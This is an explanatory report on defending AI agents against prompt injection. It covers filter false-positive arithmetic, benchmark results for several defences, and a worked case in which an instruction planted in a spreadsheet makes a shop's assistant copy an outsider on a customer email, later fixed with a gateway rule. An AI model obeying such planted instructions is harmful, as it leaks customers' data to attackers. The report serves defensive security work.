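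The ASPIRE study by He and colleagues found 96 distinct weaknesses in an undefended agent, then repeated the search with three defences. It found 78 (18.8% fewer) with MELON, 84 (12.5% fewer) with PIGuard, and 89 (7.3% fewer) with Spotlighting, which marks untrusted text with special delimiters. These are net figures from separate searches, so some of the 78 may be weaknesses that the first search missed. Even so, a team that installed any of the three would still have most of the weaknesses to fix. MELON hardly changed the success rate on the AgentDojo benchmark, which went from 52.4% to 51.0%, but on AgentDyn the rate fell from 37.8% to 30.6%.

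### Ten attacks in a million messages

Missed attacks are only half of the case against filters. Suppose the agents of a large company read a million messages a day, and ten of these contain attacks. The company's filter detects 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages. On an average day it produces

0.95 × 10 = 9.5 true alarms

0.01 × 999,990 ≈ 10,000 false alarms

Only about one alarm in 1,050 is real. If an analyst needs two minutes for each, checking one day's alarms takes more than 330 hours. Even a perfect detection rate would add only half a true alarm a day. For half of the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000. An adaptive attacker makes the ratio worse by reducing the number of true alarms without affecting the number of false ones.

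The company can do much better by raising an alert only when the agent follows a flagged message with an attempt to send data, pay money or change a record. Suppose the agent attempts one of these actions after 2% of messages. Any attack that aims at such an action has to be in that group. If harmless messages in the group are no more suspicious than others, the filter flags about 200 of them and still catches 9.5 attacks, so one alert in 22 is now real. This method misses attacks that do their harm in the reply, which need the output filter instead.

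Severity tiers reduce the urgent work further. Suppose a stricter threshold detects 70% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless messages. In the risky group, that gives 7 true alarms and 20 false ones, which one analyst can check as they arrive. For the other 2.5 true and 180 false alarms, the agent's software holds each action until the user confirms it.

That leaves about 9,800 flagged messages with no risky action after them. For these, the filter can mask the suspicious sentence and let the agent answer from the rest. Masking makes each false alarm less disruptive, though it doesn't reduce the number of them.

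| Response | True alarms | False alarms | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block every flagged message | 9.5 | 10,000 | A customer gets no answer |
| Alert only before a risky action | 9.5 | 200 | A delayed action and two minutes' work |
| Alert urgently only above the strict threshold | 7 | 20 | The same, but for far fewer people |
| Mask the sentence when no risky action follows | – | 9,800 | An answer that may lack a detail |

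### Accuracy and delay of current filters

Some classifiers have a false positive rate below 1%, but Liu found that PIGuard flagged something harmless in 59.8% of AgentDojo tasks, and the completion rates in both re-tests show the effect on the agent's work. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents a harder test, with 60 tasks in which the agent has to follow at least one helpful instruction from outside, such as a checkout page telling it to log in first. GPT-4o completed 53% of them without a defence, 10% with PIGuard and none with Protect AI. Because every task contains such an instruction, this is close to a worst case for a filter. But real web pages and emails are full of harmless instructions, and AgentDojo has few.

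With Prompt Guard 2, the agent completed 60% of the tasks when there was no attack but only 21% under attack, because the filter discarded the whole tool result whenever it found an injection.

Filter makers report better figures. Dingeto and Leeney trained their own filter, AgentRedGuard, on tool results instead of chat messages. In their tests it lowered the attack success rate by 75 to 77 percentage points on three models. It flagged none of the real harmless tool results and 0.2% of the synthetic ones. At a million harmless messages a day, a 0.2% rate would mean 2,000 false alarms daily. Training on the text that agents read is a sensible improvement, and the filter also worked on four services left out of its training. But the training attacks came from the same benchmark as the test, and Dingeto and Leeney note that such attacks share recognisable phrases.

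Delay is a smaller problem for classifiers. Dingeto and Leeney report a median of 39 milliseconds per check on an ordinary processor, so an agent that reads 25 tool results would take about one second longer. Meta reports that CodeShield's quick scan takes less than 100 milliseconds. Both figures come from the tools' developers, so a company should repeat the measurements on its own traffic. Methods that run a large model again, as MELON does, add much more delay than a small classifier.

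Filters work best when the exact text to block is known in advance. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an adaptive attacker tried to extract secrets from nine configurations in more than 20,000 attacks. Every configuration that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked. An output filter in ordinary application code let nothing through in 15,000 attacks. The testers had planted the secrets, so the filter could be given them in advance, just as the shop's filter is given its marker strings and customers' phone numbers. The result is good evidence for exact checks on outgoing text, but it doesn't carry over to a filter that has to recognise a planted instruction in an email.

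### How rules and labels fail

Authorization rules and information-flow labels can fail even though they don't depend on recognising an attack. Narisetty and colleagues apply an old standard from computer security that requires a program enforcing access rules to check every access, resist tampering and be small enough to verify. A deployment can fall short of this standard even if its rules are logically sound, and meeting it doesn't ensure that the rules are the right ones.

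**Permitted calls.** A rule can't prevent harm done through an allowed tool with allowed arguments, such as the fraudulent $450 refund. This is worst for tools that can do almost anything. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted the ideas behind CaMeL and Progent to agents that run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) and tested both on five models with 200 cases each. Neither control produced a clear reduction, and in nine of the ten comparisons the margin of error overlapped with that of the undefended agent. The result applies to these adaptations, not to the original systems. A likely reason is that a rule broad enough to allow useful commands also allows many harmful ones. The shop uses a sandbox for generated code for this reason.

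**Wrong or missing rules.** A rule can be too loose to stop attacks or so strict that the agent can't do its work. On AgentDyn, 1.7% of attacks succeeded against a GPT-4o agent using Progent, but the agent completed only 7% of its tasks. The tasks offered 33 tools on average, and Li and colleagues found that the model writing the rules struggled to assign the right permissions. Its mistakes accumulated until it had blocked almost every useful tool. An agent using DRIFT completed 30% of the tasks. Li and colleagues instructed the agents never to ask the user for confirmation, so the test leaves out the help a real user could give. The shop's few hand-written rules would avoid the rule-writing model's mistakes, but somebody has to write new ones whenever the assistant gets a new tool.

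**Stale and mistaken labels.** A label records a permission at one moment, so it can go out of date. If a courier's contract ends on Friday but a delivery file still lists the courier among its readers on Monday, the system will allow an email that it should block. The shop can avoid this by looking up the current readers before each email goes out. A label can also be wrong from the start. Narisetty and colleagues cite Willison's example of a user who pastes untrusted text into a request, which the system then treats as trusted along with the rest of the request. No published benchmark seems to measure how often either mistake happens in real companies.

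The usual agent benchmarks can't measure whether calls bypass the gateway, because their software puts the defence on the only path to the tools. The shop's team can look for forgotten direct connections by checking each tool's log for calls that are missing from the gateway's log. The team can also use the assistant's credentials to send a harmless call straight to the tool, which should refuse it.

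CaMeL completed none of AgentDyn's tasks with any model. This was almost inevitable, because CaMeL fixes its plan in advance and every AgentDyn task requires the agent to change its plan after reading something. CaMeL's results on AgentDojo are more informative because most of those tasks suit it better. There, it reduced task completion more than the other nine defences did on four of the five models that Ma and colleagues tested. CaMeL also needs about 2.8 times as many input tokens as an ordinary agent, according to figures that Narisetty and colleagues collected.

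Restrictions held up much better than filters against adaptive attackers, but under strict rules an agent may complete almost no open-ended tasks. A company that finds its agent useless will probably loosen the rules. Restrictions suit the shop because its assistant does a few well-defined jobs.

### Do the layers fail independently?

Filter makers can accept most of this and still argue that layers make attacks take more effort and produce alerts. Nasr and colleagues' figures partly support them. In the cases that the attacker eventually broke, PIGuard raised the median number of attempts from 13 to 46. If the filter flags most of the failed attempts, a typical successful attack would also set off a few dozen alarms. Those would go unnoticed among 10,000 false ones, but a company that counts alarms by sender would notice forty from one address.

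However, an attacker can spread the attempts over many addresses or practise on a private copy of Prompt Guard 2, which anyone can download. Attacks also start out so cheap that raising their cost deters few people. ASPIRE's computing costs averaged between $0.23 and $2.00 for each weakness it found in an undefended agent. Nasr and colleagues conclude that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers but that adding more of them doesn't solve the problem.

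Whether another layer helps depends on how often it fails on the same attacks as the first:

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed)

If two filters each miss 10% of attacks and their failures are unrelated, only 1% of attacks get past both. If the second misses everything the first misses, the figure stays at 10%. Protect AI, Prompt Guard 2 and PIGuard are all small classifiers trained on known attacks, so they probably miss many of the same attacks. Nasr and colleagues' attacks also got past several filters combined.

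Their data allow a rough check of whether a filter and a model fail independently. Every adaptive attack succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro without a filter, so its attack success rate with a filter shows roughly how often attacks get past that filter, which was 71% for PIGuard and 94% for Prompt Guard 2. Attacks on GPT-5 Mini without a filter succeeded in 75% of cases. If the model and filter failed independently, that rate should drop to 53% with PIGuard and about 70% with Prompt Guard 2. The measured rates were 49% and 75%. With 80 cases, each rate could be off by about ten points, so both results are consistent with independence. Prompt Guard 2 stopped so few attacks that adding it to GPT-5 Mini made no measurable difference.

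A filter and an authorization rule should miss fewer of the same attacks, because a rule about recipients doesn't depend on the wording that a filter examines. But both can miss a forged invoice. It contains no instruction for the filter to detect, and if Clara has asked the assistant to pay it, the payment breaks no rule. Adaptive attackers will look for such cases, so the two defenses may fail together more often than they did in tests on old attacks.

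The shop can measure the overlap by running its saved attacks against each layer alone and then against both. Suppose 40 of 200 attacks get past the filter and 20 get past the rules. If the failures were unrelated, about 4 attacks would get past both. If 15 do, the layers share a weakness, and the team should look at what those 15 have in common before it buys another filter.

### The approaches compared

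The approaches also differ in the guarantees they give. A statistical guarantee is a rate measured on a sample of attacks, and it weakens as an attacker keeps trying. Narisetty and colleagues quote Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks, where adaptive attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. A logical guarantee follows from the rules, so it holds for any number of attempts, but only while its assumptions are true.

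| Approach | What it stops | What it misses | Measured cost | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated red teaming | Nothing directly; it finds weaknesses to repair | Kinds of attack that the tester didn't try | $0.23 to $2.00 per weakness with ASPIRE | Statistical |
| Filter on incoming text | Familiar planted instructions | New wordings, and attacks that look like data | 2 to 35 points fewer AgentDojo tasks completed with Gemini 2.5 Pro | Statistical |
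| Filter on outgoing text | Known secrets and customer data in recognisable form | Paraphrased, translated or split data | No comparable figure | Logical for exact matches, otherwise statistical |
| Authorization rules | Calls that the rules don't allow | Harm through permitted calls | Under a millisecond per check with Cedar; with Progent, 4 points fewer AgentDojo tasks and 47 fewer AgentDyn tasks | Logical, if the rules are right and every call passes through the gateway |
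| Sandbox | Access to outside files, networks and credentials | Misuse of whatever is inside, and leaks through open connections | No comparable figure | Logical, if the isolation works |
| Information-flow control | Data sent to people whom its label excludes | Wrong labels, and false content sent to the right person | With CaMeL on GPT-4o-mini, 40 points fewer AgentDojo tasks; about 2.8 times the input tokens | Logical, if the labels and policies are right |
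| Training the model | Many attacks similar to those in training | New kinds of attack, and persistent attackers | No loss of general ability, according to OpenAI | Statistical |

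## Who tests, who writes the rules, and how a finding becomes a rule

When the shop tested its new model, attacks succeeded in 2 of the 40 scenarios, even with the output filter and the gateway rules switched on. In both, an email went to an unapproved address. Somebody now has to work out why, decide which layer should stop it, and write a rule that doesn't hinder ordinary customers.

### One finding, from the log to a closed gap

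In the first scenario, Anna attached a spreadsheet that someone else had prepared, and an instruction planted in it told the assistant to copy an outsider on her order summary. The assistant emailed Anna, as she had asked, and put the outsider's address in the copy field. The gateway allowed the call because rule 3 compares only the `to` field with the address in Anna's token. The output filter allowed it because the email contained only Anna's data. In the second scenario, the instruction came from a supplier in the email thread, and the assistant made the same kind of call.

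A security engineer first reruns each attack 30 times against the same model, prompt and tools. One works 11 times and the other twice. Even if every rerun had failed, the recorded tool call would still prove that the gap exists.

Next, the engineer removes duplicates. The two attacks count as separate weaknesses under the definition in *ASPIRE*, because the planted text enters in different places. But one missing check explains both, so the engineer opens a single ticket and attaches both attacks.

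The engineer rates the finding as high because nobody can recall a sent email, and anyone who can get a file or message into a ticket can try the attack. It isn't critical, since each successful attack exposes one customer's orders and not the whole customer table. The engineer also searches the past month's emails for signs that someone has already used the gap, and finds none.

The engineer puts the fix in the gateway instead of the system prompt or a classifier, because a check on recipients works whatever the spreadsheet contains. The email tool's developer also removes its unused blind-copy field.

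The first draft of the new rule forbids all copies. For a week, the gateway runs it in logging mode, recording what the rule would have blocked but letting every email through. The assistant sends 2,100 emails that week, and the draft would have blocked 84 (4%), all legitimate. Eighty were copied to the shop's own returns desk, which a developer had told the assistant a year earlier to include. The other four were copied to relatives at the customers' request.

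The engineer adds an exception for the returns desk:

```
// Rule 4: send copies only to the returns desk
forbid (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Mail___send_email",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"arn:...:gateway/shop"
)
when {
  context.input has cc &&
  !(["returns@shop.example"].containsAll(context.input.cc))
};
```

`has` tests whether the call includes a copy field, and `!` means "not". The rule blocks an email if any copied address is missing from the list in square brackets. It would have blocked only the four emails copied to relatives, or 0.2% of the week's emails. The head of customer support decides that those customers can forward the email themselves, and the gateway starts enforcing the rule.

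Logging mode left the gap open for a week. During that time, the team blocked the wording of the two known attacks with a pattern rule, but an attacker could have evaded the rule by rephrasing. If the engineer had found signs of real theft, enforcing the first draft immediately would have been better, even with 84 blocked emails.

Both attacks then go into the build pipeline as regression tests. The team runs them with rule 4 on and, in the test copy, with it off. If a future model ignores the planted instruction by itself, the attacks will fail in both runs, and the team won't be able to tell whether the rule works. The pipeline therefore also sends two calls straight to the gateway, which must block a copy to a stranger and allow a copy to the returns desk.

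OWASP's *5. AI security testing* asks teams to retest after a fix and calculate the remaining risk. In this case, a planted instruction can still change what the assistant writes to Anna, so the engineer records that in the ticket before closing it.

### Google Workspace's process

Google uses a similar process for Gemini in Gmail, Docs and its other office applications. Gavish describes a central catalogue of the attacks that Google's testers and outsiders find. Staff reproduce each new attack, check whether it is already in the catalogue, classify it by technique and impact, and assign it to an owner. Google also invites some researchers to live events where they can attack features before release, when flaws are easiest to fix.

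Google's Simula tool then generates variants of each attack. According to Gavish, it has increased production of this synthetic data by 75%, though that figure doesn't measure security. The variants help update several kinds of defence.

| Defence | How Google updates it | Closest equivalent at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed controls, such as user confirmation and link cleaning | Changes a configuration | Adds a gateway rule |
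| Trained classifiers | Retrains them on the variants | Waits for the classifier's maker, or changes classifier |
| Filters that use a language model | Rewrites their instructions | Edits the plain-language rule |
| Gemini itself | Trains it further | Reports the attack to the model's supplier |

A central Policy Engine manages the fixed controls. It holds the settings for basic tool calls, cleaning web addresses, and tool chaining, where an agent uses several tools in sequence. For an urgent threat, Google can add a "point fix", such as a regular expression that blocks a particular attack. This takes effect sooner than retraining. The shop's temporary pattern rule did the same job. A point fix makes sense if somebody soon replaces it with something broader.

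To find out whether a new defence helps, Google runs simulated attacks on several Workspace applications with the defence on and with it off. This is better than testing a filter by itself because it shows what the filter adds to the whole system. If the other layers already stop every attack the filter catches, the two results will be the same.

Google also splits the synthetic data into a training set and a validation set, which catches a classifier that has memorised its examples. But both sets come from the same catalogue, so a good result is only weak evidence that the classifier would catch a new kind of attack. Gavish reports that training Gemini has lowered the success rate of attacks without making the model less efficient in routine work, but gives no rates. The post is useful as documentation of a process, but it isn't evidence of how safe Workspace is.

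### The maker, the deploying company or an outsider

Google makes the model, runs the application and writes the policies, so its teams only have to pass a finding to each other. The shop rents its model, and practitioners disagree about who should test a system like that.

The model's maker knows the model best and can retrain it, which protects every customer at once. But it can't know that the shop's email tool has a copy field. The shop knows its tools and which outcomes it must prevent, and it can check the logs, but it probably has nobody who attacks agents professionally. Forrester's *How To Build AI Red Teams That Actually Work* describes security teams that have to protect systems they didn't design, didn't know about and can't easily test.

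An outside tester has less reason to want a good score and may try things that neither company thought of. But outside testing adds cost, and it usually covers one version of a system that may change the following week. Quality also varies, and OWASP's *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation* lists a separate guide with criteria for choosing a provider or tool.

The dispute became more concrete on March 9, 2026, when OpenAI (2026) announced that it would buy Promptfoo, the maker of the scanner that turns a company's own rules into tests. OpenAI planned to build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for creating and running companies' agents. The platform would then let developers test an agent where they build it and keep records of the tests for oversight.

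TinyFish, which sells agent technology, makes a good case for this arrangement in its newsletter. It argues that most teams skip red teaming because it sits outside their normal workflow, so including testing in the platform means more testing overall. It adds that scattered testing does little for independence if most teams never get around to it.

The same newsletter says the arrangement deserves scrutiny because OpenAI now sells the model, the platform and the test. The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies* says developers across the industry, including teams at Anthropic and Google, adopted Promptfoo believing it belonged to the developer community and not to one vendor.

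Ownership of a testing tool matters even if nobody falsifies a result, because the owner decides which attacks to develop first, how strict the default judges are and how quickly the tool supports a rival's new model. Erez and colleagues compared judges and found that changing the judge alone can greatly alter a reported success rate.

Promptfoo's founders, Webster and D'Angelo, promised in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* to keep the tool open source and to support many providers. The first promise has held so far. In November, Agent Security Index still listed the tool under the permissive MIT licence, with a release in late October. The licence lets anyone read the code or continue developing it under another name, but it doesn't let them inspect Promptfoo's remote attack generator. A company that runs a model from one of OpenAI's rivals may now be sending a description of its application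 to OpenAI.

Other testing companies are also joining larger ones. Agent Security Index lists six commercial platforms, and half of them have a new owner or expect one:

| Testing company | Buyer | Announced |
|---|---|---|
| SPLX | Zscaler, a network security company | November 2025 |
| Enkrypt AI | Anaconda, which distributes Python software | August 2026 |
| Dreadnode | CrowdStrike, a security company | November 2026, not yet complete on November 9 |

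The free scanners garak, PyRIT and AI-Infra-Guard come from large companies too. Gray Swan and Adversa AI have no corporate parent, but they aren't necessarily neutral either, because both sell runtime protection alongside testing and a bad test result could help them sell it. Tools from public bodies, such as the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect framework, avoid this conflict but leave more of the work to the user.

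How much the tester's independence matters depends on what the test is for. If a program reads the gateway's log and finds an email to a stranger, the result is the same whoever owns the scanner. Built-in testing is therefore fine for checking whether yesterday's change reopened a gap. Independence matters more when a model judges whether an attack succeeded, or when a company needs the result to convince a customer or regulator. The shop could run its own tests on every build and hire an outsider before a major change, such as letting the assistant pay refunds to a new bank account.

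### How many deployments anyone tests

TinyFish's remark that most teams skip red teaming is a vendor's impression, and little public evidence exists to check it against. The best available figures are on the use of one tool, Promptfoo. Webster and D'Angelo put the number of developers who have ever used it at more than 350,000, with 130,000 active in a month. They also say that over a quarter of Fortune 500 companies have teams that depend on it.

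That last figure means at least 125 companies. The Next Web reports that just over 30 Fortune 500 companies ran Promptfoo's paid platform in production in July 2025. Growth may explain some of the difference, but the larger figure also includes any company where even one developer uses the free tool. Promptfoo also runs ordinary quality tests, so some of its users may never use it for red teaming.

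Neither number measures how many of a company's agents are tested for security, or whether anyone fixes what the tests find. Measuring that would take an audit of a representative sample of deployed systems. No such audit seems to be public, so claims that testing is now standard, or that hardly anyone does it, are guesses.

### Who may write which rule

The shop's copy gap began with a misunderstanding between two employees. The developer of the email tool assumed that the gateway checked every recipient, while the engineer who wrote rule 3 assumed that the tool had only one recipient field. Each did a reasonable job, but nobody was responsible for the email tool as a whole.

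A workable division gives each kind of rule to whoever has the knowledge it needs:

| Rule | Who writes it | What that person knows |
|---|---|---|
| The fields a tool accepts, fixed database queries, permit rules for a new tool | The tool's developer | What the tool does and what it needs |
| Forbid rules, filter settings, sandbox limits | The security team | How attackers have got in elsewhere |
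| Who may receive which data, and the exceptions | The data owner, here the head of customer support | Which uses are legitimate |

Forbid rules override permit rules in Cedar, so the shop can let developers add permit rules for their own tools without waiting for the security team, as long as only the security team can change the forbid rules.

Things also go wrong when one group does everything. The security engineer's first draft would have cut off the returns desk, because the engineer didn't know the desk received copies. A data owner working alone might approve an exception for a courier and forget to revoke it when the contract ends. The shop therefore gives each exception an owner and an expiry date, and the exception lapses unless the owner renews it.

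OWASP's *AI Red Teaming* recommends starting with an inventory of every AI system in operation, because a company can't assign rules for a system it has forgotten. The inventory rates each system by its autonomy, the sensitivity of its data and its potential impact. Each system then gets a clear owner for its risks.

Responsibility between companies is less settled. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which reports on a May meeting of more than 400 participants, lists clarifying the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users as future work. If a model update makes an old attack work again, for example, the shop can't assume that its supplier will notice or warn anyone. Its contract should require the supplier to give advance notice of updates so that the shop can run its regression tests first.

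### Voluntary guidance

OWASP's red-teaming manual is the most detailed of the current guides, and no company has to follow it. OWASP released version 1.0 on October 20, 2026. NeuralTrust (2026), a security vendor that contributed to it, describes what each of the eight phases involved in the draft that OWASP opened for comment in July:

| Phase | What the testers do |
|---|---|
| Planning | Agree on objectives, skills and what the test may touch |
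| Reconnaissance | Learn how the system behaves, for example which model it probably uses |
| Surface mapping | Chart every entry point, data flow and guardrail, and match known threats to them |
| Exploitation | Carry out the attacks, including injections, poisoned documents and attacks hidden in images |
| Persistence | See whether an attack outlasts the conversation, for example in the agent's memory |
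| Impact | Establish which data leaked and how far the damage could spread, and rate the severity |
| Reporting | Give reproducible scores, including success rates and false positives |
| Remediation | Turn each confirmed attack into a regression test and a means of detection |

The shop did most of this when it handled the copy gap, but it didn't check for persistence. An instruction that the assistant saved to a customer's notes could return in a later conversation. The team also hasn't set up any detection yet. An alert whenever rule 4 blocks an outside copy would be enough, since it would probably produce only about four harmless alerts a week, judging by last week's log.

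NIST's guidance for agents is mostly unfinished. Its recent documents call AI "Super Intelligence", or SI, because an executive order of September 29, 2026 requires federal agencies to use that name. The draft *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026) classifies attacks and mitigations and defines terms for them. It focuses on agents (NIST, 2026) and is open for comment until December 18. The draft should help testers and developers describe the same attack in the same words, but it is more a reference for writing standards than a checklist.

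NIST intends its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* to provide a list of things to do. SP 800-53 is NIST's catalogue of security controls, and an overlay adapts it to one kind of system. The planned overlays include one for single agents and one for groups of agents. By October 2026, NIST had published only a concept paper and an outline for predictive AI (systems that forecast or classify). NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, a broader guide to cybersecurity risks from AI, is also still a draft. For now, testers can get the most from NIST's earlier advice to adapt attacks to each new system.

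### Legal duties in the EU

The EU's AI Act imposes testing and security duties, but most don't apply yet. Lawmakers postponed the main deadlines in an amendment known as the AI Omnibus. National Law Review reports that the amendment came into force on July 27, 2026, six days before the first of those deadlines. The dates below come from the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

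| Who has the duty | What the Act requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Makers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Adversarial testing of the model, with records | August 2, 2025 (August 2, 2027 for models already on the market) |
| Providers of high-risk systems in listed areas, such as hiring and education | Testing before release, and appropriate cybersecurity | December 2, 2027 |
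| Providers of high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | The same | August 2, 2028 |

The first duty, from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, covers only the most capable models, whose effects could spread across the EU market. It doesn't settle the dispute about outside testers. The European Commission's *Recital 114*, an explanatory passage of the Act, allows either internal or independent external testing, as appropriate.

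For high-risk systems, the European Commission's *Article 9* requires testing against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the provider has defined beforehand. Setting the threshold first keeps a provider from choosing one that the system has already met. But the article gives no number, and whether a system passes can depend on the unit. The shop's last test could be reported as an attack success rate of 5% per scenario, which would fail a 1% limit, or 0.05% per attempt, which would pass.

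The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who exploit vulnerabilities to alter their use, outputs or performance. That description seems to cover prompt injection, though the article doesn't name it, and attacks on confidentiality are listed separately. The "appropriate" level of protection will depend partly on technical standards, and the Future of Privacy Forum cites delays in those standards as one reason for the postponement.

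The shop's assistant answers questions about parcels and refunds, so it probably isn't high-risk, and neither article would require the shop to red-team it. That would change if the shop adapted the assistant to screen job applicants. But the EU's general data protection law already applies to the customer records. Its Article 32 requires security suited to the risk, including, where appropriate, a process for regularly testing whether the protections work.
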